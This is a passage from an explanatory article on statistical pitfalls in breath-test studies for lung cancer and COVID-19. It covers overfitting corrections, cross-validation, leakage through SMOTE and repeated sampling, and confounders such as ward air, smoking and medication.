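| eNose and clinical facts | 0.88 | 0.69 (0.58–0.80) | 0.67 (0.56–0.78) |
| Clinical facts only, GC-MS group | 0.73 | – | – |
| GC-MS only | 0.97 | 0.64 (0.50–0.78) | 0.65 (0.53–0.78) |
| GC-MS and clinical facts | 0.96 | 0.66 (0.53–0.80) | – |

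*Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. A dash means that the article gives no corrected figure.*

The GC-MS model misclassified 4% of the people in its own training data. In leave-one-out testing, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The choice of compounds was also unstable. When the team refitted the model to 1,000 resampled versions of the cohort, the compound chosen most often appeared in only 54% of the models.

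These figures make it hard to tell whether breath adds anything to what a doctor already knows. The abstract compares the apparent 0.96 of the combined GC-MS model with the apparent 0.73 of the clinical model, which favours the model with more measurements to overfit. But comparing the corrected 0.65 with 0.73 would favour the clinical model, because its figure is uncorrected. The clinical model for the GC-MS group had eight variables to choose from, and by the formula above, a model fitted to eight useless variables without a penalty would reach about 0.70 in a group this size. The corrected clinical figure could therefore be well below 0.73. In the eNose group, the clinical model misclassified 40.4% of people, whereas calling every nodule cancerous would have misclassified 38.2%.

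Ten of the 34 benign cases in the eNose study were historical controls from an earlier study. The team had no nodule sizes or Brock scores (a standard estimate of cancer risk) for them, so it left both measures out of the clinical model. Adding them back for the 79 newly recruited people raised that model's apparent AUC from 0.67 to 0.73, so the main comparison used a weakened clinical model. The historical samples could also have differed for reasons unrelated to cancer, such as the age of the sensors. A model that identified only those ten as benign and scored everyone else at random would have an AUC of 10/34 + 0.5 × 24/34 ≈ 0.65. There is no evidence that this happened, but leave-one-out testing couldn't have ruled it out, because whenever one of the ten is left out, the other nine stay in the training data.

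Afridi and colleagues report the corrected results in their abstract and call the work "proof‐of‐concept rather than evidence of clinical readiness". The press coverage was less careful. Xinhua's *Breath test shows promise for identifying cancerous lung nodules* (2026) and Healthcare in Europe's *Early diagnosis of lung cancer from breath samples* (2026) both draw on a Griffith University statement and quote the study's corresponding author, Chamindie Punyadeera, saying that the two breath methods showed "substantially better discrimination" than models using clinical information alone. That is true only of the uncorrected figures, and neither article mentions that the AUCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 after correction. Both do say that the test is not meant to replace biopsies.

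### Estimating and removing the optimism

Statisticians call the gap between apparent and true performance optimism. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, give the full steps of the bootstrap correction in its most common form, due to the statistician Frank Harrell:

1. Fit the model to the whole cohort and calculate its apparent AUC.
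2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the cohort at random, putting each person back after the draw, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat every step of model-building on this sample, including the choice of features.
4. Calculate the new model's AUC on its own sample and on the original cohort, and subtract the second from the first.
5. Do this many times (Iba and colleagues used 2,000), average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent AUC.

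However, each new model is tested on many of the people it was trained on. The chance that a bootstrap sample leaves out a given person is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.368, so about 63.2% of the original cohort was also in the model's training data. With few patients and many features, this overlap makes the correction too small.

Afridi and colleagues used a variant called .632+, which relies mainly on the people missing from each sample. It first calculates an overfitting rate R, the share of the model's apparent advantage over guessing that disappears on the missing people. It then takes a weighted average of the two AUCs, with a weight on the missing people of

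w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R).

The combined eNose model had an apparent AUC of 0.88 and a relative overfitting rate (R) of 0.60. Its AUC on people left out of the bootstrap samples was therefore 0.88 − 0.60 × (0.88 − 0.50) ≈ 0.65. The .632+ correction gives this AUC a weight (w) of about 0.81, so the corrected AUC is 0.19 × 0.88 + 0.81 × 0.65 ≈ 0.69, as published. The GC-MS model's apparent AUC of 0.97 and corrected AUC of 0.64 imply an R of about 0.79 and an AUC of only about 0.60 on the people left out.

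These corrections are uncertain in small studies. Iba and colleagues simulated cohorts with as few as three events (such as cancers) per candidate variable. When half the people had the event, Harrell's correction still left the AUC up to 0.04 too high. The .632+ method was nearly unbiased for lasso models, but its estimates varied more from one cohort to the next. The GC-MS study had about one cancer per compound, a harder case than any they simulated. *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model* (2025), a simulation study based on gene activity in head and neck tumours, also found the conventional bootstrap too optimistic when there are many features.

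Leave-one-out testing can also make a model look worse than it is. In the GC-MS group, leaving out a person with cancer leaves 51 cancers among 74 people, or 68.9%. Leaving out a person without cancer leaves 52, or 70.3%. A model that has learned nothing tends to predict the average of its training data, so it gives people with cancer slightly lower scores than people without it. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that logistic regression on random data had an average AUC of 0.23 when tested this way, instead of the correct 0.5. When they corrected the imbalance in four analyses of real medical data, the AUCs rose by only 0.005 to 0.021. The Brisbane figures of 0.65 and 0.67 may therefore be slightly low, but the bootstrap gave similar results. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction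 in Small Data Sets*, found that bootstrapping and repeated cross-validation were more accurate on pregnancy data than leave-one-out testing or a single split, neither of which they recommend.

### Nested cross-validation

Most algorithms have settings that researchers must choose, such as the strength of the lasso's penalty. Researchers often run cross-validation with several settings and keep the one with the lowest error. That error tends to underestimate the error on new data, because it was the lowest partly by luck.

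In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to class, and tuned one setting of a classifier on each. The true error was 50%, but the cross-validated error at the best setting averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

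Nested cross-validation fixes this with two loops. The outer loop sets one group of people aside. The inner loop runs cross-validation on everyone else to choose the settings, then uses those settings to train a model on the same people. The outer loop then tests that model on the group set aside, and the process repeats for the next group. Each round may choose different settings, and the result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. Afridi and colleagues tuned and tested their models this way, leaving out one person at a time in both loops.

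In Varma and Simon's noise experiment, the nested estimate of error averaged 54.2%. They attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but one more sample of pure noise can't make a classifier more accurate. The class imbalance that Austin and colleagues describe is a more likely cause, because leaving out one of the 40 samples always puts its class in the minority among the other 39.

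Both methods work only if they repeat every step that used the diagnoses. Choosing the features beforehand, using all the patients, would be a form of leakage. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* (2026), a study predicting antibiotic resistance in intensive care, tuned its model once and kept the same settings in every bootstrap round, so it describes its estimate of optimism as a lower bound. Few researchers use nested cross-validation at all. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (2026), a review of a field with similarly small studies, found it in only 7.1% of studies, while 26.4% had more features than training samples.

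### Choosing the best of many algorithms

Researchers can also overfit by trying many models and reporting the best. Suppose ten algorithms each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a team tests them all on the same 50 people. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured accuracy would average about 80%. Algorithms tested on the same people tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the highest would still average about 77%.

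The team used the test set to choose among the algorithms, so it became part of the training, even though the algorithms had not seen it before. An unbiased estimate of the chosen algorithm's performance requires testing it on another group of people.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, ran a larger experiment on gene data from two cancer studies. They shuffled the diagnoses so that the genes could not predict them, then applied 124 variants of ten standard methods with cross-validation. The median error of the best variant was 31% in the colon data and 41% in the prostate data. Part of the colon result is due to unequal groups, because calling all 62 samples tumours would give an error of 35%. The prostate groups were nearly equal, and calling every sample a tumour would give an error of 49%. Most of the bias came from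 choosing among the ten methods rather than from tuning them.

They suggest that researchers without fresh test data publish their best result alongside the best result they get after shuffling the diagnoses. For the colon data, this means reporting a lowest error of 11% with the real diagnoses and 31% with shuffled ones. Both figures come from searching the same 124 variants, so the comparison accounts for choosing the best one. The review by Yang and colleagues pooled eNose accuracy from each study's best algorithm without accounting for that choice.

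### Why a perfect correction says nothing about another hospital

*Developing clinical prediction models* (2024), a step-by-step guide, points out that bootstrapping and cross-validation test a model only on the patient population used to develop it. A larger cohort doesn't change this. Suppose a hospital samples 10,000 people, with the cancer patients in one room and the controls in another, and a model learns to recognise the air in each room. With so many people the model barely overfits, so the apparent, bootstrap-corrected and nested cross-validated AUCs will all be high and nearly equal. At a hospital that samples everyone in one room, the model will do no better than guessing.

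Researchers sometimes offer bootstrap correction as a substitute for external validation. *Development and validation of a 24-h predictive model* (2026) presents a model from a single hospital that predicts how severe a patient's acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) will become. To address the lack of external validation, the researchers ran 1,000 bootstrap rounds, and the AUC went from 0.970 to 0.969. This is good evidence that the model fits its own hospital's patients without much overfitting, but the bootstrap samples included no patients from other hospitals.

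The correction gives a better starting point for predicting an external result. If the Brisbane team took its GC-MS model to a second hospital, it could expect an AUC of about 0.65, minus whatever the model lost through differences in air, equipment or patients.

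## Leakage of test data into training

Cross-validation and bootstrapping can expose an overfitted model only if the test patients' data had no influence on it. Leakage breaks that condition by letting information about the test data reach the model or its developers during training. The test score is then too high, and more resampling won't reveal the problem if every resampled test has the same fault.

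*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage more broadly, as any spurious link between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It sorts leakage into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set; preprocessing on all the data; feature selection on all the data; duplicate records |
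| Illegitimate features | A feature that stands in for the outcome |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Test data older than the training data; related samples, such as two from one person; biased sampling |

The last group uses "leakage" in a broader sense. It includes sampling bias, as when a team tests a model at one hospital and claims accuracy at others, even though no test data reached the model in training.

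Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews that had found leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's web page for the project, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, raised the count to 648 papers in 30 fields in its latest table, from May 2024. These totals are a poor measure of how common leakage is, because a field is listed only after somebody has found errors in it, and a single review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. The share of papers affected varies widely between reviews, from 39 of 50 in radiology to 3 of 15 in a medical review from 2024. Breath analysis is not on the list. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

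### One person on both sides of the split

Many studies take several samples from each person. If researchers split the samples at random, most people have samples in both the training and the test data, and a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the person.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb et al., 2017) gives a small example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings. A model trained on nine of a person's recordings classifies the tenth correctly every time, because nobody else walks at that speed. When all ten of a person's recordings are held out, accuracy drops to about 50%, because the model has learned each person's walking speed, which doesn't help it classify someone new.

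The effect can be large in real data. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites work on brain scans in which splitting the data by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30–50%. Breath samples from the same person may be similarly recognisable, since diet, gut bacteria and smoking differ between people and often change little from one day to the next.

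GeNose C19, a COVID-19 breath test that went into public use in 2021, shows how to check for this problem. Nurputra, Kusumaatmaja and colleagues (2022) describe the laboratory study behind the test in *Fast and noninvasive electronic nose for sniffing out COVID-19*. They sampled 43 people with COVID-19 and 40 without it at two hospitals in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, every day until discharge, which gave 615 valid samples, about 7.4 per person.

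Suppose the team had put a random 80% of the samples into training and 20% into testing. A test sample would come from a new person only if all of that person's other samples, 6.4 on average, had also landed in the test set. The chance of that is

0.2^6.4 ≈ 0.00003.

Among 123 test samples, the expected number from people absent from the training data would be about 0.004, so the model would in effect be tested only on people it had been trained on.

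The actual split was 70/30, made at random within the positive and the negative samples. The chance that a test sample came from someone with no samples in the training set is then 0.3^6.4 ≈ 0.0005, so the expected number of such samples among the 185 in the test set is about 0.08. Some people probably gave fewer samples than average, which would raise this number slightly. Even if ten people had given only one sample each, about three test samples would be from people absent from the training set.

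All of this assumes that the team assigned samples individually. They probably did, since the article describes a split of "breath samples" and doesn't mention keeping each person's samples together. Nurputra and colleagues also repeated the analysis with one sample from each of the 83 people, which makes this kind of leakage impossible, and got the same test AUC as in the main analysis, 0.969.

That is good evidence that repeated sampling does not explain the whole score, but it is not conclusive. The test set was 30% of 83 people, or only 25, so the interval around the AUC of 0.969 is roughly 0.90 to 1. The article also doesn't say whether the team retuned the model. If the team kept the settings from the 615-sample analysis, it had chosen them partly using data from some of the 25 people in the test set.

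The headline sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 95.7% cover all 615 samples, including the 70% used to train the model. On the test samples alone, the four algorithms had sensitivities of 86–94% and specificities of 88–95%. The published interval for sensitivity, 92.7% to 97.3%, was also calculated as if the 333 samples came from 333 people, but they came from 43, an average of 7.7 samples each. If errors on samples from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + (7.7 − 1) × 0.5 ≈ 4.4 times as large, and the interval about twice as wide.

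Researchers can sample the same person repeatedly without leaking test data into training if they keep all of that person's samples in the same set. Schoenaker and colleagues did 944 breath tests in their bowel-cancer study, and 60% of the patients had more than one, but they report the sizes of their training and test sets in patients.

Splitting by person can underestimate performance when there are few people, because the test group may differ from the training group by chance. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, recommends using both splits, on the grounds that splitting by sample overestimates performance and splitting by animal underestimates it. Splitting by person matches how a test meant for new patients would be used.

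Information can leak between training and test sets even when no person appears in both. For *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected one breath sample from each of 1,234 people in Moscow over 13 weeks. Nobody could be in both sets, yet AUCs were 0.05 to 0.12 lower when the team tested on weeks left out of training than when it used random cross-validation. Sensor readings drift from week to week, and the researchers recruited different diagnostic groups in different weeks, so a model can use weekly differences in the readings to help predict the diagnosis.

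The Moscow split differs slightly from the test a clinic would face, because the diabetes model was tested on the first three weeks of data and trained on later weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan would call this temporal leakage in a model that forecasts future events. It is less serious in a diagnostic model, but it still makes the 0.05 to 0.12 only a rough guide to what happens when sensors age after training.

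### Preparing the data before the split

Researchers usually process the data before fitting a model, and each processing step can leak information from the test data into the training data. How much this distorts the test results depends mostly on whether the step uses the diagnoses.

Software standardises a sensor's readings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If it calculates both from the whole cohort, the people in the test set shift them a little, but this usually tells the model almost nothing about who is ill. Scaling can still make test results look better than they would be in practice. If every reading at a new hospital is too high, standardising the new patients as a group removes the excess, but a doctor with one patient has no group to standardise against. Developers can detect this problem by checking whether the software can process a single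 new person. Poddiakov and colleagues avoid it by scaling each person's readings separately.

Choosing features before the split is much worse, because the choice depends on the diagnoses. In the earlier example of 75 people and 48 columns of random numbers, adding up the ten best columns gave an apparent AUC of about 0.83. If a researcher picks those ten columns, and their directions, using all 75 people and then cross-validates the sum, the AUC stays at about 0.83, because nothing is left to fit and every held-out person gets the same score as before. If the researcher instead repeats the choice inside each fold, without the held-out people, the AUC averages about 0.5. A warning sign in a paper is a cross-validated score for one fixed list of compounds chosen on the whole cohort. The Princeton table lists a genomics review in which 23 of 41 papers had selected features on training and test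 data together.

Oversampling can be the most damaging of all. Many cohorts have far more people in one group than in the other, and a model trained on them tends to neglect the smaller group. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) adds artificial members to it. It takes a real person's measurements *a*, picks a similar person *b* from the same group, and creates

new record = *a* + *u* × (*b* − *a*),

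where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The new record lies on the line between two real people. If a researcher does this before splitting, *a* can land in the test set while blends of *a* are in the training set, all with the correct label attached.

In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of oversampling before splitting data into training and test sets. They generated 10,000 records of five random numbers each and labelled a random 10% as positive. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE, an oversampling method, after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

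Eleven studies had reported near-perfect results, after oversampling, in predicting premature birth from a public set of 300 recordings of the womb's electrical activity. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt all eleven and could get close to the published figures only by oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. One study had reported an AUC of 0.994. The rebuilt version scored 0.993 when the team oversampled first and 0.624 when it split the data first, which is the correct order. Across the eleven, the correct order gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.62. The team had to guess some details of the original methods, but it chose the most favourable options, so a missing detail is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

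Applying SMOTE before the split does not always raise the score. *Lung cancer risk prediction using interpretable ensemble models* compared both orders on lifestyle and clinical data, and one of its models had an AUC of 0.985 with SMOTE before the split and 0.990 with SMOTE after it. A model this close to perfect has little room to improve, and the two AUCs come from different validation sets, only the first of which contained synthetic people.

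### The lung-cancer study that used SMOTE

*Advancing accuracy in breath testing for lung cancer*, which called a random fifth of its data an external validation set, balanced its data with SMOTE. Its participants were 111 patients with lung cancer and 44 healthy health-care workers. The article mentions the random split and then SMOTE but doesn't state which the team did first, though the published results narrow down the possibilities.

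*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) explains how to check whether a model's published scores are possible. A model gets a whole number of answers right, so a test set of a given size can produce only certain percentages. If none of these match the published figures, either the figures or the description of the test must be wrong.

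A fifth of 155 people is 31, but the external test set cannot have been that size. The study's decision tree had an accuracy of 0.91 on that set, while 28 right answers out of 31 would give 0.90 and 29 would give 0.94. A set of 100 records, 48 with cancer and 52 without, fits the results of every algorithm.

| Algorithm | Cancer records correct | Control records correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
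| k-nearest neighbours | 42 of 48 (0.88) | 52 of 52 (1.00) | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | 44 of 48 (0.92) | 47 of 52 (0.90) | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 41 of 48 (0.85) | 38 of 52 (0.73) | 0.79 |

The published confidence intervals also fit 100 records better than 31. The article reports an interval of 0.87 to 0.98 for an accuracy of 0.94, which is what 100 records would give, whereas 29 correct out of 31 would give about 0.79 to 0.99.

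But the whole study had only 44 controls, and a fifth of them is about nine. So at least eight of the 52 control records must have been synthetic or copies, and probably more than forty were.

This could have happened in two ways. If the team ran SMOTE before splitting the data, the training and test sets both contained blends of the same people, and the external score is inflated as in the noise experiment. If the team split the data first and ran SMOTE on each part separately, no test data leaked into training, but the perfect specificity of several algorithms would be based on about nine real people and synthetic points on the lines between them. Running SMOTE first seems more likely because it is simpler, but the numbers fit both explanations. Either way, the external AUC of 0.96 does not measure accuracy on 31 new people.

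The study also scaled each sensor's readings "across the database", so the scaling depended partly on data from people in the test set. This probably made little difference compared with the synthetic records.

### Tuning on the test set

Picking the best of several algorithms by their test scores is also a form of leakage. No test records enter the training data, but the developers use what they learn from the test scores to choose the model. In the earlier example, this produced a measured accuracy of 80% when the true accuracy was 70%. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this multi-test leakage, and the term also covers using the test data to choose a model's settings.

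The GeNose team soundly tuned the settings of its four algorithms by cross-validation on the training data. But it then chose the deep neural network over the other three because the network's training and test results were high and the most alike. Because the test set influenced that choice, the network's test score is no longer independent. This probably inflated the score only slightly, since there were only four candidates.

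Organisers of prediction contests prevent leakage by withholding the test data until entries close. In most research, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the same people hold all the data from the start. An outsider can rarely detect leakage from a paper. The best evidence is a dated log of every time anyone scored a model on the test set, and a log with more than one entry needs an explanation.

### A feature that records the diagnosis

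Sometimes one of a model's inputs is a consequence of the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs to treat it.

Such a feature can give a model a high AUC by itself. Suppose 90% of people with a diagnosis take a certain drug, compared with 2% of everyone else. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is (1 + sensitivity − false-alarm rate) / 2, here (1 + 0.90 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.94. Among people who have not yet seen a doctor, nobody has started the drug, so the AUC is 0.5.

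Breath models can have this kind of leakage when developers add clinical facts to the sensor data, or when a treatment changes the breath. Warning signs include a near-perfect score and a single feature that does nearly as well as the full model, which developers can check by testing each feature alone. But a strong feature may be legitimate, and statistics cannot determine whether it is. Someone who knows the clinic has to check whether each feature's value would exist when the doctor uses the test.

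### What an auditor should ask for

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which researchers argue in detail why each type of leakage is absent. The Princeton page reports that nobody could have caught the errors in four studies of civil-war prediction by reading the papers. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for diagnosing appendicitis in children, warns that scaling or feature selection on the whole dataset often doesn't show in the published description. An auditor therefore needs files and code to check the answers on an info sheet.

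The first item is a split file with one line per sample, giving the person's code, the date, the device, the room and the side of the split. Counting the codes that appear on both sides takes seconds, and the result should be zero. For the GeNose study, this file would show whether anyone's samples were on both sides, which the article leaves open. The count can't detect people enrolled twice under different codes, or samples that share a week or a room. The auditor can use the other columns to repeat the split by date and by place and see whether the score falls, as it did in Moscow.

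The auditor should next ask for the code of the whole pipeline and confirm that every step learns only from the training part of each fold. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* sets out a suitable order. The study first set aside 123 of 615 records for testing. It then used only the other 492 to calculate the values for filling gaps and the means and standard deviations for scaling, and ran SMOTE on them last. In cross-validation, it recalculated the gap-filling values for every fold. Code like this rules out leakage from scaling, feature selection and oversampling, but only for steps in the code. The SMOTE study dropped two of its 32 sensors after inspecting the readings by eye, and the GeNose team excluded samples it considered invalid. Such decisions may be harmless, but code that starts after them cannot show whether the person making them knew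 the diagnoses.

The third request is for the developers to shuffle the diagnoses, as the Amsterdam ARDS study did, and repeat every step from the raw data onwards a few hundred times. The AUC should then average about 0.5, and a clearly higher average means that something is leaking. A single run is not enough because, with 43 cases and 40 controls, chance alone can put its AUC anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63.

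With repeated samples, developers need to shuffle diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's samples share one label. If the samples were split at random, a model that recognises people will then still score an AUC far above 0.5, which reveals the leak. If the developers instead shuffle labels sample by sample, recognising a person no longer helps, and the AUC drops to 0.5 despite the leak. They must also shuffle before feature selection and SMOTE, and repeat any search among algorithms, or the run will not test those steps.

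Shuffling cannot detect a feature that records the diagnosis, because it breaks the link between that feature and the diagnosis along with all the others. Nor can it detect anything else that differed between patients and controls when the researchers took the samples. In the GeNose study, the people with COVID-19 were in isolation rooms with a separate exhaust system, and the controls were on the common ward. A model that had learned to distinguish the air in the isolation rooms from the air on the ward could pass all three checks.

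## Confounding: learning something other than the disease

A confounder is a difference between patients and controls, other than the disease, that a model can use to tell them apart. For example, a model that tells isolation rooms from an ordinary ward has learned a confounder. Resampling cannot expose a confounder, as the earlier example of cancer patients and controls in separate rooms showed.

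A factor confounds a breath test only if it differs between patients and controls and also changes the breath sample or the sensor readings. Disinfectant in the air is not a confounder if both groups breathe it equally, nor is a difference in height if height does not affect breath.

### A model that detects only the ward

Suppose a study has 100 patients and 100 controls. Nurses take samples from 90 of the patients and 20 of the controls on one ward, and from everyone else in a clinic.

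| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled on the ward | 90 | 20 |
| Sampled in the clinic | 10 | 80 |

A model that detects only the ward's air gives everyone on the ward a high score and everyone in the clinic a low one. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. To find the AUC, pick one patient and one control at random. In 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of such pairs, the patient was on the ward and the control in the clinic, so the model ranks them correctly. In 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% it ranks them the wrong way round. In the other 26% both people were in the same place and have the same score, which counts as half right. The AUC is therefore

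0.72 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.85.

If the hospital then samples everyone in one room, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

Confounding can also inflate the AUC of a test that does detect the disease. Suppose the breath contains a weak disease signal with an AUC of 0.64 by itself, and the model ranks people first by ward and then by this signal. It gets 64% of the same-place pairs right, so its AUC is 0.72 + 0.64 × 0.26 ≈ 0.89. In a single room the AUC drops to 0.64, so most of the test's published advantage over guessing came from the ward.

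### What else changes a breath sample

Room air varies within a single hospital. *Variation of volatile organic compound levels within ambient room air* (Hewitt, Belluomo and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of air collected on ten weekdays in five places at St Mary's Hospital in London, including an endoscopy unit and an outpatient clinic. The air differed between the places and between morning and afternoon, probably in part because of cleaning products. The breath of one team member, who had fasted overnight and spent at least ten minutes in each place, did not differ detectably from place to place.

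Hewitt and colleagues find this reassuring, but they caution that the sample was small and still recommend collecting room air alongside breath. The exposure also lasted only ten minutes, and a patient who has been on a ward for a week has had far longer to absorb its solvents. The same paper cites two studies of sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. One found that the level in hospital staff's breath had risen by the end of a working day, and the other found the gas in the breath of hospital workers but not of people who worked elsewhere. Hospital work could therefore leave a chemical trace that distinguishes controls such as the 44 health-care workers in the lung-cancer study that used SMOTE.

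Researchers disagree about how much room air is acceptable in a breath sample. *Volatile Organic Compounds, Bacterial Airway Microbiome, Spirometry and Exercise Performance*, a study of people born with a hernia of the diaphragm, discarded every compound whose level in room air exceeded 20% of its level in breath, which removed 20 of 32 compounds. *Pioneering noninvasive colorectal cancer detection with an AI-enhanced breath volatilomics platform* reports a median ratio of breath to room air of only 1.28, but concludes that the test was independent of the air because the two sets of levels were only weakly correlated. Under the 20% rule a compound needs a ratio of at least 5, so more than half of the compounds in the colorectal study would fail.

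Smoking is harder to assess. *Common Strategies and Factors Affecting Off-Line Breath Sampling* calls it the most important factor to control and lists acetonitrile, benzene and toluene among compounds that are higher in smokers' breath. But *The Use of Breath Analysis in the Management of Lung Cancer*, a review, cites a comparison of five smokers with five non-smokers in which the levels returned to baseline after 15 minutes. It also cites another study that found no difference.

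The largest eNose study of the question has a confounder of its own. Principe, van Bragt and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Smoking Status on Exhaled Breath Profiles*, used the SpiroNose on 593 people with asthma or COPD who had ever smoked and 303 who never had. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.74. However, 356 of the ever-smokers had COPD, compared with 8 of the never-smokers. A model that detected COPD perfectly and smoking not at all would have an AUC of

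(1 + 356/593 − 8/303) / 2 ≈ 0.79.

The 0.74 is therefore not evidence that the device detects smoking. The device could not separate ever-smokers from never-smokers among people with asthma alone or among healthy people.

Recent smoking could still confound this eNose's results, so Principe and colleagues, whose affiliations include the device's maker, go a little too far in concluding that it is not a confounder. In the validation group, the eNose distinguished healthy people who currently smoked from those who never had with an AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.53 to 0.71). The effect is weak, but it could still help a model identify lung-cancer patients, because they are much more likely to smoke than healthy volunteers.

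Age could confound almost any breath test, because many diseases become more common with age. The lung-cancer review describes conflicting evidence on whether age changes breath. One team found a difference between people aged 9 to 31 and people aged 46 to 89, while others found none, though one of those studies had only 20 people. If age does change breath, it could account for much of a test's apparent accuracy. For example, if patients are 65 years old on average and controls 55, with a standard deviation of 10 years in each group, age alone gives an AUC of Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76.

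Food changes breath within hours. In *Membrane inlet mass spectrometry method for food intake impact assessment*, average breath acetone was about 30% lower after a meal in both men and women. This becomes a confounder when patients are fasting before an operation and controls come in after lunch. Many protocols ban food, drink and smoking for two to three hours before the test, but according to *Breathomics*, a review of breath tests for breast cancer, nobody has established how much this helps. Not all studies impose such a ban. *Exhaled breath analysis with the use of an electronic nose*, a trial in people with melanoma, recorded that 34 of 62 patients had eaten within the previous three hours.

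Medicines may be the hardest confounder to remove, since patients take them because they are ill. *Exhaled Volatile Organic Compounds as Markers for Medication Use in Asthma* (2019) reports that breath alone could identify people taking salbutamol, a drug that opens the airways, with an AUC of 0.82, and people taking steroid tablets with an AUC of 0.79. Scarlata and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaugg and colleagues on 50 people with asthma or COPD, in which salbutamol changed the exhaled compounds and a placebo did not. Evidence conflicts on whether inhaled steroids have a similar effect. A model trained on treated asthma patients and untreated controls could therefore learn to detect inhaler use instead of asthma, and would then fail on patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

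Patients' and controls' samples can also differ because of when they were collected and how they were stored. Thavasi and colleagues report that time of day and stable differences between individuals can together account for a substantial share of the variation in healthy people's breath. Storing breath in bags can change it further. Nalophan, the bag material Hewitt's team used, keeps compounds stable for up to 12 hours. If a laboratory analyses the controls' bags at once but leaves the patients' bags overnight, a model can tell the groups apart by the age of the samples.

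### Three COVID-19 studies with different recruitment

Early in the pandemic, three research groups tried to detect COVID-19 with an eNose. They recruited people in very different ways.

Wintjens, Hintzen and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the electronic nose for pre-operative SARS-CoV-2 screening*, tested the Aeonose on 219 people at Maastricht University Medical Center. They sampled hospital staff with symptoms at a staff clinic and COVID-19 patients on their nursing units. *Multiplexed Nanomaterial-Based Sensor Array for Detection of COVID-19 in Exhaled Breath* (2020) describes a test of another device in Wuhan on 49 COVID-19 patients, 58 healthy controls and 33 people with other lung infections. For *Proof of concept for real-time detection of SARS CoV-2 infection* (2021), Snitz, Andelman-Gur and colleagues set up an eNose at a drive-through testing station in Tel Aviv. Drivers held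 a valve to one nostril for 80 seconds, then drove about ten metres for their swab, so nobody knew at the time of the breath test who was infected.

| Study | Infected | Not infected | Where the team sampled them | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintjens and colleagues | 57 | 162 | Nearly all infected people on a nursing unit, all others at a clinic | 0.74 (0.66–0.82)* |
| Wuhan sensor array | 49 | 58 | All infected people in one intensive care unit | 0.81 (0.70–0.89) |
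| Snitz and colleagues | 27 | 476 | Everyone at one drive-through station | 0.58 (0.46–0.70)* |
| Snitz and colleagues, infected people without symptoms | 14 | 476 | The same station | 0.63 (0.47–0.79)* |

*Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. An asterisk marks an approximate interval calculated from the AUC and the group sizes.*

The descriptions of where the Maastricht and Wuhan groups sampled their patients come from Snitz and colleagues. The Wuhan AUC comes from the review *Potential for Early Noninvasive COVID-19 Detection Using Electronic-Nose Technologies*.

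The AUC was lowest where infected and uninfected people came through the same drive-through lane, as one would expect if part of the signal in the other two studies came from the testing location. Snitz and colleagues note that patients housed together might share things like hospital food and laundry detergent. At the drive-through, one infected person might have just eaten a tuna sandwich and another might have put on perfume.

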